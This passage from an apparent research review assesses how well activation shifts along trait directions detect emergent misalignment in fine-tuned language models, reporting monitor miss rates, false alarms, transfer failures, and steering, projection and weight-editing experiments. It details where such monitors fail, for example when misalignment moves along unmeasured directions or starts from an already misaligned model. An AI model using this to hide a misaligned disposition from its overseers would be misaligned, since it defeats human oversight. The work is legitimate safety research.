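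These miss rates all depend on the 6% threshold. The length of the drift had a high miss rate but a good AUROC, so the random directions may also have ranked checkpoints better than their miss rate suggests. The comparison shows that seven arbitrary measurements of the drift can't replace the seven alignment traits in this monitor, but it doesn't show that a shift along one trait ranks models better than the length of the drift does.

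### Insecure and secure code

The advantage of measuring along a direction is clearer when two models have moved equally far. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned both versions of Qwen2.5-32B with rank-32 LoRA on insecure and secure answers to the same 6,000 coding requests. The shifts below are averages over five seeds, with standard deviations. The lengths are for the first seed and come from dividing the published projections by the corresponding cosines.

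| | Base, insecure | Base, secure | Instruct, insecure | Instruct, secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation shift | 8.6 ± 1.4 | 0.2 ± 0.8 | 7.9 ± 1.2 | 0.4 ± 1.2 |
| Length of the whole drift | 55 | 53 | 78 | 80 |
| Misaligned answers | 1.8% | 0.4% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

Drift length is not a useful measure here, because in the instruction-tuned version, training on secure code moved the activations slightly further than training on insecure code did. Shifts along the misalignment direction, however, differ by at least 7.5 units between the two kinds of training in both versions.

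The contrast in behaviour is much less certain than the contrast in shifts. The 95% interval for the difference in misaligned answers is 0.8 to 6.3 percentage points for the instruction-tuned model and 0.5 to 2.8 for the base model. These intervals are not directly comparable with the standard deviations of the shifts, because the intervals come from resampling questions and the standard deviations come from repeating the training. But at misalignment rates this low, eight questions measure behaviour rather imprecisely, while the difference in activations is easy to see.

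Part of that difference may come from how Drake and Eberstadt built the measurement. They took the direction from LoRA models trained on insecure code, by comparing those models' misaligned and aligned answers. The insecure-code models are therefore partly measured against themselves, while the secure-code models had no influence on the direction. The choice of layers may also enlarge the difference. The researchers measured the shift in the late layers because only insecure code moved the activations towards misalignment there.

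The measurement isn't fully circular, because the direction separates two kinds of answer and is not the drift itself. Directions from independently trained seeds were similar, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 between them. The direction was also present to some extent before fine-tuning. In the base model's activations, it distinguished misaligned answers from aligned ones with an AUROC of about 0.89, which fell to chance when the labels were shuffled. Extracting the direction from the starting model with prompts, as in Chen's method, would still have been a cleaner test.

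This experiment is evidence that the shift can detect the effect of harmful data, but it is weak evidence about whether the shift ranks models correctly. Of the two versions trained on insecure code, the base model had the larger average shift but only about half the rate of misaligned answers. The difference in shift is smaller than the variation between seeds, so the order could easily be chance. The same internal change may also affect the two versions' answers to different degrees. When Drake and Eberstadt steered the base model along the misalignment direction, its answers mostly became incoherent rather than coherently misaligned.

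### Correlations with behaviour

Nghiem's team also checked its monitor against a second measure of behaviour, a safety score based on 140 new prompts, 20 for each of the seven traits. GPT-4o mini grades each answer as 0, 1 or 2. Although the team had fitted the monitors only to the rate of misaligned answers, the predicted rate correlated at 0.91 with the fall in the safety score across the 468 test checkpoints. The two measures use different prompts and different judges, so the monitor must be detecting more than the quirks of one set of prompts and its judge.

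The 0.91 correlation is between behaviour and a random forest's prediction from seven activation shifts, not between behaviour and a single shift. The forest weighted the traits and allowed for nonlinear relationships. It was fitted separately for each model, which removed any differences in scale between models. The correlation is a fair test of how well the seven shifts predict behaviour when calibration data is available. The relationship is likely to be weaker for a single raw shift without calibration data.

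The sports experiment trained four models once on reckless advice and again on safe advice, giving eight average results. Across these, the predicted rates of misaligned answers correlate at 0.97 with the observed rates. The correlation falls to about 0.54 when the predictor is the combined length of the seven shifts, relative to the starting activation. This is mainly because the models' activations shift by different amounts for a given amount of misalignment. Mistral had the highest rate of misaligned answers, but its combined shift was smaller than that of Llama trained on safe advice.

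Even the correlation of 0.97 hides errors that would matter to someone grading test models. These are the four models trained on reckless advice:

| Model | Predicted misaligned answers | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 14.7% | 26.4% |
| Llama | 16.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemma | 16.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen | 6.4% | 7.4% |

All four predictions are too low, and Mistral, the most misaligned of these models, has the third-highest. The correlation is high mostly because of the gap between these models and the four trained on safe advice, which all have low predictions and almost no misaligned answers.

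The following table lists these coefficients with others from the same two studies. Pearson correlations measure how closely the points fit a straight line, and rank correlations use only the points' order. An asterisk marks figures calculated from published averages or interval midpoints.

| Study and sample | Behaviour | Internal measure and unit | Pearson | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nghiem and colleagues, 36 final models | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o as judge | Rate predicted from seven shifts | 0.94 | 0.89 |
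| Nghiem and colleagues, same models | Misaligned answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Rate predicted from seven shifts | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Nghiem and colleagues, 468 checkpoints | Fall in safety score | Rate predicted from seven shifts | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Nghiem and colleagues, 117 checkpoints of each model | Fall in safety score | Rate predicted from seven shifts | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Nghiem and colleagues, 8 sports averages | Misaligned answers | Rate predicted from seven shifts | 0.97* | |
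| Nghiem and colleagues, 8 sports averages | Misaligned answers | Combined length of seven shifts, relative to starting activation | 0.54* | |
| Drake and Eberstadt, 4 averages for LoRA on code | Misaligned answers | Shift along one direction, raw units | 0.87* | |

The first row is the most useful for comparing finished test models because it includes each run only once. Its correlation of 0.94 is close to the highest one could expect, because even the misalignment rates from GPT-4o and Gemini, which judged the same answers from these models, correlated at only 0.97, and the small number of questions adds more noise. The predictions also separated the 24 dangerous models from the 12 safe ones without error. But a third of the models stayed safe, so this correlation too partly reflects the gap between safe and dangerous models.

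The rank correlations within single models suggest that finer comparisons are less reliable. For Qwen, the Pearson correlation with the safety score was 0.92, but the rank correlation was only 0.68. This can happen when a few badly misaligned checkpoints lie far from the rest and the order of the others is mostly noise. The monitor also missed 21% of the Qwen checkpoints that the safety score classed as dangerous.

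The 0.87 in the last row comes from just four points in two clusters, so it shows little more than that insecure code raised both the shift and the rate of misaligned answers. All the coefficients in the table concern broad misalignment, so they don't separately test Chen's result for sycophancy or hallucination. A researcher grading a sycophantic test model can't assume that a sycophancy shift follows behaviour equally well.

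### When the alarm goes off

In Nghiem's test, the activation shift usually gave no advance warning of a change in behaviour. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor first flagged four at an earlier checkpoint than the behavioural change, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four at a later one. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with a range from 10 steps late to 20 steps early.

How early the alarm came varied with the model and the data. On risky financial advice, it came an average of 10 steps early for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen, but it was not early on average for Mistral or Gemma. All five false alarms occurred in runs that later crossed 6%, so they may also have been early warnings.

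The design makes it difficult to find a longer lead. The team measured activations and behaviour only every ten steps, and a single answer out of 72 can decide whether a checkpoint is above 6%. They also fitted the monitor to the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint, so an early alarm counted as an error. A monitor fitted to the rate 20 steps later might give more notice. The result supports using the shift to decide which checkpoints need a full behavioural test, but gives little reason to expect the shift to predict misbehaviour before a test could find it.

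## Large shifts in models that behave normally

Harmless fine-tuning can shift a model's activations along a trait direction most of the distance that harmful fine-tuning does. The resulting model has almost none of the disposition, so a researcher who measures only the shift will overestimate how strongly the fine-tuning instilled it.

### Two Llama runs at the same point

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on insecure code and, in a separate run, on subtle misinformation. Both runs moved the model's activation about 0.49 times its starting length along the main axis of drift. Harmlessness (0.60) and helpfulness (0.52) have the largest weights in this axis, so moving along it mainly means losing both. The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, and the misinformation model 29.2%. With 72 questions, that is at most three answers against about 21, so the difference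 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The overlap also affected the monitors. One that used only the position on this axis missed 41 of the 217 dangerous test checkpoints, 35 of them from Llama. A likely reason is that the fitting data included Llama's insecure-code runs, which had large shifts but few misaligned answers. The monitor that used all seven shifts missed none of Llama's dangerous checkpoints. But its fitting data included the same insecure-code runs, so this doesn't show how it would handle a harmless profile that wasn't in that data.

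### Safe and reckless answers to the same questions

The sports experiment gives a cleaner comparison because, for each seed, Nghiem's team drew the same 1,000 questions for both sets of answers. They also used the same training settings. Both sets were first-person stories about extreme sports, but one endorsed recklessness and the other was careful. The lengths below combine the seven trait shifts, relative to the starting activation, and are midpoints of the published intervals.

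| Model | Length, reckless | Length, safe | Safe as share of reckless | Misaligned, reckless | Misaligned, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.57 | 0.41 | 72% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Qwen | 0.28 | 0.18 | 65% | 7.4% | 0.46% |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.08 | 36% | 26.4% | 0% |
| Gemma | 0.39 | 0.12 | 31% | 21.7% | 0% |

In Llama and Qwen, most of the shift would have happened without any reckless advice. Llama trained on safe answers shifted further than any of the other three models did when trained on reckless ones. Without the matched run, a researcher could not tell from the figure of 0.41 that this model was harmless.

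The pattern across the seven traits did help distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. For the safe Llama models, the random forest predicted a misalignment rate of 3.4%, about a fifth of its prediction for the reckless ones, although their shift was 72% as long. Over all 24 runs, it wrongly flagged two of 216 safe checkpoints and missed six of 96 dangerous ones. The six it missed had measured misalignment rates between 6.1% and 8.3%, just above the 6% cut-off. Four of them were from Qwen, the model with the mildest misalignment, so the forest missed half of Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints.

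### Long harmless training

Harmless drift can also build up over time. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. The runs lasted 626 steps, about five times as long as in the main experiment. Fewer than 6% of each model's answers were misaligned throughout, but an alarm based only on position along the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints.

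To correct for this, the team gave the alarm two more inputs, the number of training steps so far and the average shift per step. A shift of 0.3 after 60 steps is 0.005 per step, while the same shift after 600 steps is 0.0005. The team also added a long harmless run on another dataset, Bitext, to the fitting data. The new alarm estimates the probability that more than 6% of a checkpoint's answers are misaligned and goes off when that probability exceeds 50%.

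The alarm flagged none of the Alpaca checkpoints in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and 2.8% of those in Gemma. It also caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice, so it wasn't just classifying all long runs as safe. But the results were sensitive to the cut-off. At 40%, the alarm would have flagged a quarter of Qwen's Alpaca checkpoints, and at 60% it would have missed about a quarter of Llama's dangerous ones. The test also used only one harmful dataset. Harmful training at a low learning rate might shift a model slowly enough to look like Alpaca training.

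Adding the seven trait shifts to the step count made this alarm less reliable. A version using the same kind of classifier flagged 95% of Llama's Alpaca checkpoints and 47% of Qwen's. The trait profile had separated safe from reckless training when both runs were short, but it didn't do so for longer training, probably because the fitting data contained so little long training.

Some of these false alarms may be partly real. "Harmless" here means that a model gave few misaligned answers to 72 questions. Kaplan cites earlier work in which long fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakened models' resistance to sycophancy, and harmless data can also weaken safety training. A researcher who finds an unexpected sycophancy shift should therefore test the model with questions that invite flattery before dismissing it.

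### Movement back towards the base model

Some harmless shifts occur because fine-tuning undoes changes made by earlier training. Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant by instruction tuning. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the base model's mean activation from the instruction-tuned model's to get an alignment axis. A negative drift cosine on this axis means fine-tuning moved the model back towards the base model.

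They measured it for four versions of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, trained on insecure or secure code with LoRA or full fine-tuning:

| | Insecure, LoRA | Secure, LoRA | Insecure, full | Secure, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement along the alignment axis | −58.8 | −62.2 | −123.1 | −117.2 |
| Misaligned answers | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The drift cosines all lay between −0.75 and −0.80, so this direction accounts for 56% to 64% of the squared length of each drift. The misalignment direction accounts for about 1% in the insecure-code LoRA model. The only model with a noticeable rate of misaligned answers moved the least along the alignment axis. The fully fine-tuned models moved about twice as far but gave almost no misaligned answers. Format probably explains part of the movement, since all four models were trained on code in plain text without the usual chat markers.

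These results bear on a disagreement about what emergent misalignment is. Kaplan adopts Giordani's view that it is an erosion of existing alignment rather than the learning of new behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt argue that erosion can't explain it, because their models eroded about equally whether or not they became misaligned. The misaligned model differed in its movement along the misalignment direction. However, their alignment axis includes everything that instruction tuning changed on average, such as tone and answer format, so a narrower loss of safety training could still matter without showing up in these cosines.

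Generic movement inflates a trait shift only if the trait direction overlaps with it. In Drake and Eberstadt's models, the cosine between the alignment axis and the misalignment direction averaged only about 0.04 in magnitude, so 62.2 units of movement along the alignment axis would add or subtract about 2.5 units along the misalignment direction. If the cosine were 0.3, the effect would be about 19 units, more than twice the 8.8-unit shift they measured in the insecure-code LoRA model. Calculating this cosine is an easy check whenever the base model is available.

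Nadaf found generic movement in the weights too. For several datasets, he calculated the first update that training would make and compared it with the direction in weight space that most increases a model's preference for prepared misaligned answers over aligned ones. The cosine was 0.0192 for insecure code, 0.0233 for harmless chat, and 0.0316 for insecure code with the link between request and answer destroyed, compared with about 0.000003 for a random direction. The first step on harmless chat therefore favours misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code. Nadaf could detect the effect of harmful intent only by comparing insecure code with the same code presented as educational, and the difference was about 7% of the effect they had in common.

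### Representing a trait without expressing it

A shift can reflect real movement towards a trait and still overstate how often the model shows it. In Nadaf's steering experiment, weak steering moved the activations in the same direction as stronger steering, but not far enough for the judge to mark any answer as misaligned.

How large a shift must be to change behavior depends on the model. Drake and Eberstadt steered a base model and got incoherent answers. They attribute these to a gap between representation and expression, in which the model contains the misalignment direction but can't reliably turn it into coherent misaligned answers.

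Their other experiments complicate this account. When they added a misaligned instruction-tuned model's direction to the base model, 71 of 2,000 answers were coherent and misaligned, compared with 18 for a random direction and 11 without steering. In a later test with recalibrated steering strengths, the base model again gave misaligned answers, but the behaviour of two instruction-tuned models barely changed. It is therefore unclear which kind of model has the larger gap. The experiments suggest that the same push along a direction can change one model's behaviour and leave another's almost unchanged.

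The gap between shift and behaviour can vary even within one model. The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time in the plain training format and 2.1% in the chat format, with the same weights. In samples of 800, those rates are about 38 and 17 answers. A shift measured on fixed prompts in one format is a single number, so it can't match both rates. The rates differ by about 0.37 on the probit scale, or 0.7 units of shift in the invented calibration from earlier. Researchers should therefore measure the shift and the behaviour in the format they care about, and recalibrate if the format changes.

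### What the corrections cost

With a matched control, the researcher subtracts the shift of a model trained on harmless answers to the same questions:

$$\text{net shift} = (\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}) \cdot d$$

The subtraction cancels out the starting model's mean but combines the noise of two training runs. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.2 in Drake and Eberstadt's code experiment, so the difference would have a standard deviation of about 1.7.

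The control doubles the number of training runs, and someone has to write the harmless answers, which the financial and sports datasets that Drake and Eberstadt used did not include. The two runs also need the same length and settings. Unrelated harmless data is a poor substitute, as Nadaf's result for harmless chat suggests. Subtraction also hides any change that both runs cause. If both runs made the model more sycophantic by the same amount, the net shift would be zero, so reporting the original shift as well is useful.

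A profile over several traits needs no control for each new run, but fitting the monitor takes a lot of sampling and scoring. Extracting the seven directions takes only 2,100 prompts per model. To fit a monitor for one model, however, Nghiem's team sampled 72 answers from each of 156 checkpoints, or 11,232 in all, and the judge scored each answer twice. That many answers would be enough to test about eight finished models with 1,344 answers each. A researcher with only a few test models to compare would do better to measure their behaviour directly, while a team that fine-tunes the same model repeatedly can reuse the monitor across many runs.

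Correcting for training length requires at least one long harmless run per model, plus judging to confirm that the run stayed harmless. The version that Nghiem and colleagues tested also no longer measures how misaligned a model is, because its alarm estimates only the probability that the misalignment rate is above 6%. Checkpoints with rates of 7% and 30% can both receive a probability close to 100%.

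## How the training method and the starting model change the reading

A researcher who has calibrated the activation shift on one set of fine-tuned models will want to use it on others. If the new models had a different kind of training, the same shift can correspond to a different rate of misbehaviour, because behaviour depends on the whole activation and the shift covers only one direction. Suppose misbehaviour also depends on movement $u$ along a second direction. On the probit scale,

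$$\Phi^{-1}(p) = a + b\,s + c\,u$$

If one training method always moves the model $k$ units along the second direction for each unit of shift, then $u = ks$, and the calibration curve has a slope of $b + ck$. With $a = -2$, $b = 0.3$, $c = 0.2$ and $k = 1$, the slope is 0.5 and a shift of 4 corresponds to a rate of 50%. The same shift corresponds to 21% for a method with $k = 0$ and 79% for one with $k = 2$, so a curve that fits the first method perfectly can still give the wrong rate for the other two.

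### LoRA rank in a 32-billion-parameter model

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code at four LoRA ranks and with full fine-tuning:

| Training | Drift cosine | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | – | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
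| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.3% | – |

Within LoRA, the drift cosine and the rate of misaligned answers both fall as rank increases. Models trained at higher ranks answered in code more often, but the rate also falls among prose answers, so the change of format doesn't explain the trend.

However, each rank had only one training run, and behaviour at a fixed rank varied a lot between seeds. At rank 32, one seed gave only one misaligned answer out of 251 coherent prose answers. The shifts varied much less, with standard deviations of at most 1.4 around averages of about 8 units. With five values, none can be more than about 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, so even that seed must have had a shift of at least 5.7. The fall from rank 1 to rank 64 is large, but the order of neighbouring ranks could easily be chance.

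A straight line through the three LoRA points with known cosines, extended to the full fine-tuning result at a cosine of −0.10, predicts a misalignment rate of about −10%. A line on the probit scale predicts about 0.03%, or one answer in 3,400, and the judge's own errors could produce more than that. We would therefore see a rate near zero whether full fine-tuning had made the model safer than the original or had left its disposition unchanged. A measure that can still fall when the rate is zero, such as the model's preference between prepared answers, might distinguish the two.

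The results for secure code make the first interpretation less likely. Over four seeds of full fine-tuning, the instruction-tuned model's drift cosine averaged −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code, a difference of −0.008 with a standard deviation of 0.032. Full fine-tuning on code seems to move this model away from the misalignment direction whether or not the code is secure. With secure code as the control, the net movement is close to zero, which agrees with the model's behaviour. This comparison works only if the control is also fully fine-tuned, because LoRA on secure code produces almost no shift.

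### Why more capacity might mean less misalignment

Drake and Eberstadt explain the series by how much each training method can change the model. A low-rank addition has little capacity to learn a new coding habit, so training uses a misaligned persona that the model already represents and that makes insecure code more likely. With more capacity, training can build the habit separately, without using the persona.

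One experiment measured how quickly the training loss (how badly the model predicts the training answers) changed as the model was steered along the misalignment direction. Before fine-tuning, the slope was −0.52 on insecure code, so moving towards misalignment made the answers easier to predict. After full fine-tuning, it was −0.004, so the direction had become almost irrelevant to the task.

But this explanation has gaps. The slope on secure code was −0.37, about 70% as steep, yet LoRA on secure code hardly moved the model along the direction. And if training doesn't require a persona, the shift should be near zero, not negative.

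Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. Full fine-tuning might first make the model misaligned and then undo it, but at eight checkpoints during training the rate never exceeded 0.75%. Or the main part of the weight change might cause misalignment that the rest hides, but when Drake and Eberstadt kept only the largest component, the drift cosine was −0.12, and it stayed negative however many components they kept.

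### The opposite trend in smaller models

Nghiem and colleagues found that misalignment rises with rank. They trained their four models at ranks 4, 16 and 128, with one seed for each combination of model, dataset and rank:

| Model | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 27% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 37% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 10% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 19% | 25% |
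| All four | 7% | 23% | 29% |

The direction of the drift changed little with rank. Its cosine with the rank-16 drift was at least 0.95 at rank 4 and at least 0.89 at rank 128. Cosine doesn't measure how far the models moved, so we can't tell from these values whether the shift grew along with the misalignment.

For full fine-tuning, the team found a cosine of at least 0.91 with the matching LoRA drift in all 24 runs on harmful advice. That looks incompatible with a drift that changes sign, but the experiments differ in several ways:

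| | Drake and Eberstadt | Nghiem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 32 billion parameters | 7 to 9 billion |
| Data for the rank series | Insecure code | Insecure code, bad medical advice and sycophancy |
| Harmful data for full fine-tuning | Insecure code and three kinds of harmful advice | Misinformation and risky financial advice |
| Source of the direction | Misaligned and aligned answers from LoRA models | Opposed prompts given to the starting model |
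| Where they measured | Late layers | One layer near the middle |

Model size probably accounts for part of the disagreement. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated their rank series on the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, the rate stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. The rate fell with rank only at 32B, so there is no reason to expect a fall in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. But the flat results in small models don't explain why a rate would rise with rank.

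The rise may come from the data. Drake and Eberstadt found that full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned at 32B and 24% at 7B. At 32B, the rate was 13.9% for risky financial advice and 6.4% for reckless sports advice. In both studies, full fine-tuning on harmful advice produces strong misalignment. The reversal concerns insecure code, on which Nghiem's team ran no full fine-tuning. Their rank series includes insecure code, but they report the rates by model, not by dataset, so the rise could come mostly from the medical advice. Even with insecure code, the reversal doesn't always occur. Drake and Eberstadt point out that Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by full fine-tuning on insecure code.

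The definition of the direction matters too, because the cosines in the two studies measure different things. Nghiem's team compared the two drifts with each other, using only their seven trait shifts, while Drake and Eberstadt compared each whole drift with a misalignment direction. Two drifts can point almost the same way and still have cosines of opposite sign with a third direction. A cosine of 0.91 puts the drifts about 24 degrees apart. Cosines of +0.17 and −0.10 with the misalignment direction correspond to angles of 80 and 96 degrees, which differ by only 16 degrees, so both results could hold in the same model.

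Several explanations remain untested. Nobody in either study trained a 32B model on medical advice at different LoRA ranks, and Drake and Eberstadt list LoRA on medical advice only as a prediction of their account. They also didn't check whether the reversal still appears with a direction extracted from the starting model using prompts.

Another possibility is that the apparent effect of rank comes from how strongly each training step acts. LoRA multiplies its additions to the weights by a factor that depends on the rank, so changing the rank also changes the strength of each step. Nghiem's team used a factor of 64 divided by the rank, which falls from 16 at rank 4 to 0.5 at rank 128. Drake and Eberstadt used a variant that divides by the square root of the rank, so changing the rank affects step strength differently in the two studies.

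### Using a LoRA scale on full fine-tuning

Even when activations drift in the same direction under LoRA and full fine-tuning, a shift of a given size may not mean the same thing in both. In the LoRA runs of Nghiem and colleagues, the position along the main axis of drift grew for about 60 steps. In full fine-tuning, it reached roughly its final level within 10 steps. A larger shift in a LoRA run therefore usually means that training has gone further. Under full fine-tuning, the shift is nearly the same at steps 10 and 100, so we can't judge from its size how far training has gone.

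The monitors fitted on LoRA runs predicted rates that were too low. At the usual cut-off of 6%, the random forest missed 83 of the 382 dangerous checkpoints (21.7%), the other nonlinear version missed 21.5%, and the linear version missed 31.2%. The forest's figure is uncertain, with an interval of 11.5% to 32.8% when whole runs are resampled. More than a third of the forest's misses came from Qwen's three runs on risky financial advice, where it missed 30 of 39 checkpoints even though the runs ended with about 32% of answers misaligned.

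Lowering the forest's cut-off from 6% to 3.5% reduced the missed share to 8.9% and wrongly flagged 2.6% of safe checkpoints. But the team found this cut-off from the true rates of the same runs. Anyone applying it to a new model would first have to judge answers from fully fine-tuned models, which is the work the monitor is supposed to save.

The 468 checkpoints in this test also include Mistral's runs on number sequences, in which the model broke down and gave many unusable answers. The forest missed no dangerous checkpoints in those runs, so excluding them would slightly raise the share of dangerous checkpoints it missed.

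### Moving to another model

Nghiem and colleagues also applied monitors fitted on their four smaller models to two models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 14B and Microsoft's Phi-4. Here "refitted" means fitted again on the new model's own fine-tuning runs:

| Monitor | Qwen2.5 14B, dangerous checkpoints missed | Phi-4, dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, not refitted | 100% | 0% |
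| Linear, not refitted | 34.5% | 0% |
| Random forest, refitted | 16.4% | 0% |
| Linear, refitted | 30.9% | 0% |

The random forest missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints of Qwen2.5 14B, giving each a prediction below 6%, although it still usually ranked them above the other checkpoints (AUROC 0.83). The linear monitor did better, perhaps because a forest learns many thresholds from the models it is fitted on, and a new model's shifts can fall on the wrong side of them.

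It is hard to predict which models the monitors will transfer to. They failed on a model from the same family as Qwen2.5 7B, which was in the fitting data, but worked on Phi-4, even though the fitting data included nothing from its family. On Phi-4, however, the forest wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe checkpoints, and the linear monitor wrongly flagged 14.7%.

Refitting recovered most of the loss for Qwen, but the forest still missed nine of the 55 dangerous checkpoints. Without a refit, the predicted rates can't be relied on, and at most their order is useful.

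### Starting from a misaligned model

The runs described so far all started from well-behaved models. When Nghiem and colleagues started from models that were already misaligned, the monitor fitted on ordinary runs never raised an alarm, so it missed every dangerous checkpoint. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if its true rate was above the alarm cut-off, and the result was the same at every cut-off they tried from 5% to 30%.

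A likely reason is that the shift measures only the change since the start of the run. If an earlier fine-tune moved a model 8 units towards misalignment and a second one moves it another 0.5, the shift measured for the second run is just 0.5.

Recalibrating the monitor on misaligned starting models fixed the earlier failure but caused another. At every cut-off from 5% to 15%, the new monitor flagged all the safe checkpoints along with the dangerous ones, so it is of little use for screening. It worked best at a cut-off of about 22%, where it missed 21% of the checkpoints above the cut-off and wrongly flagged 10% of those below it. With only nine test runs, the interval for the missed share is 0% to 53%.

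Measuring from the original well-behaved model would give 8.5 units in the example, which is closer to what the researcher wants to know. To do this, the researcher needs access to the original model and has to know that someone had already fine-tuned the starting model. This approach also assumes that the shifts from the two stages of training add up along the direction as the calibration requires.

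### Steering during training

The reading becomes harder to trust when researchers use the trait direction to control the training itself. Chen and colleagues added a trait's direction to the activations during fine-tuning to stop a model from learning the trait. Drake and Eberstadt instead subtracted the misalignment direction while fully fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice, then switched the steering off and tested the model. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three seeds. Steering with random directions of the same length gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%.

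Drake and Eberstadt attribute the rise to compensation. If the training data favour activations that lie 5 units along the direction, and steering subtracts 4, the model has to learn a shift of 9 to end up at 5. When the researchers switch the steering off, nothing cancels the extra 4 units. Adding 4 units during training would do the opposite, because the model would need to learn a shift of only 1. This simple explanation accounts for both results, but not for why random steering lowered the rate.

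The most direct test would be to measure the shift after training. Drake and Eberstadt report the rates and the coherence of the steered models but not their final shifts, so we don't know whether the shift grew as the misalignment doubled. Even if it did, an existing calibration curve might not apply. The extra 4 units would be a response to the steering rather than to the data, and they might come without the other changes that normally accompany a shift of that size. Steering would have changed $k$ in the formula at the start of the section.

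### Removing the direction or editing the weights

Another way to use the direction is to remove it from the activations at every training step. This is called projecting it out:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d, \qquad h' \cdot d = 0$$

Drake and Eberstadt did this in the late layers while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA, and stopped projecting before they tested the model. It gave misaligned answers 1.6% of the time, compared with 4.4% when they used a random direction instead.

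They conclude that removing the direction helps when the harm in the data is hidden, as in insecure code, and backfires when it is open, as in bad medical advice. But their two experiments also used different interventions. A model can cancel a constant subtraction by learning to add the same amount, but it can't cancel a projection, because $h' \cdot d$ is zero whatever it learns. Nadaf eliminated misaligned answers by projecting out persona directions, so projection can work even when training would otherwise cause a lot of misalignment. Projecting out the direction while training a 7B model on bad medical advice would show whether the data or the intervention made the difference.

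Where the projection takes place also matters. Nadaf applied the same projection to the weight gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights. The rate was 26.6%, against 26.7% for the comparison model. With the directions blocked in the updates, training still reached the same behaviour through other changes to the weights.

Editing the weights after training also failed to remove the disposition, which survived all three edits that Nadaf tried. After the most precise edit, misalignment set in at the same dose as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the activation pattern that carries it had formed again inside the space that the edit had cleared. That percentage isn't an activation shift, and it can't be converted into a rate of misaligned answers. But removing a direction from the weights may not remove it from the activations, so a researcher who checked only the edited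 weights would wrongly conclude that the disposition was gone.

After any of these interventions, the shift along the direction used is a poor measure of whether the intervention worked. Projection removes the component along $d$ before it reaches the later layers during training, so the training loss gives the model no reason to increase or reduce it there. A small shift afterwards is therefore partly a result of the method. The model may have learned the same disposition along other directions, as Fel and colleagues' image classifier did when they penalised it for using one direction for the background.

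Extracting a new direction for the same trait helps only a little. If training removes all movement along the old direction, the new one can measure only movement along its component perpendicular to the old one. The reworded prompts of Nghiem's team had an average cosine of 0.88, which gives that component a length of $\sqrt{1 - 0.88^2} \approx 0.47$. Judged answers are the better test because they don't depend on the direction.

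The shift remains more informative if the intervention never uses the direction. In another experiment, Drake and Eberstadt added text to the training examples describing the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. The instruction-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero, and its shift along the misalignment direction fell close to zero. The training didn't act on that direction, so the smaller shift is separate evidence that the model didn't acquire the disposition.

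## What one direction captures of malice, sycophancy and deception

Even when the model, training method and layer all match the calibration, a trait direction may capture only part of the disposition. If fine-tuning moves the activations along another direction, the measured shift equals the size of that movement multiplied by the cosine between the two directions. A movement of 10 units gives a shift of 2.7 if the cosine is 0.27, but only 0.3 if the cosine is 0.03, which is well within the variation between training seeds. A small shift can therefore mean either that little changed or that the change happened along a direction nobody measured.

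### Malice has a different direction in each dataset

Drake and Eberstadt extracted misalignment directions from Qwen2.5-32B models trained on insecure code and on three kinds of harmful advice. These are the cosines between the directions after whitening:

| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Medical | | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Financial | | | 0.04 |

Code directions from different training seeds had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so chance differences between runs can't easily explain values this low. But the researchers compared seeds only for code, and the other directions might vary more. Sampling noise is a smaller concern because, although each direction came from only 38 to 177 misaligned answers, directions from two halves of the same answers agreed almost perfectly.

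The training method could also have caused the pattern, because the code direction came from LoRA and the other three from full fine-tuning. If so, the three advice directions should be more similar to each other than to the code direction, but the most similar pair is code and medical advice.

Averaging the four directions would help with these datasets. The sum of the four has a length of $\sqrt{4 + 2 \times 0.67} \approx 2.31$, and its cosine with the code direction is

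$$\frac{1 + 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.11}{2.31} \approx 0.61$$

For the other three, the cosine with the average direction is between 0.51 and 0.64, so the average would capture more than half of a movement along any of them. But if a new dataset's direction had a cosine of 0.1 with each of the four, the average would capture only 17% of a movement along it.

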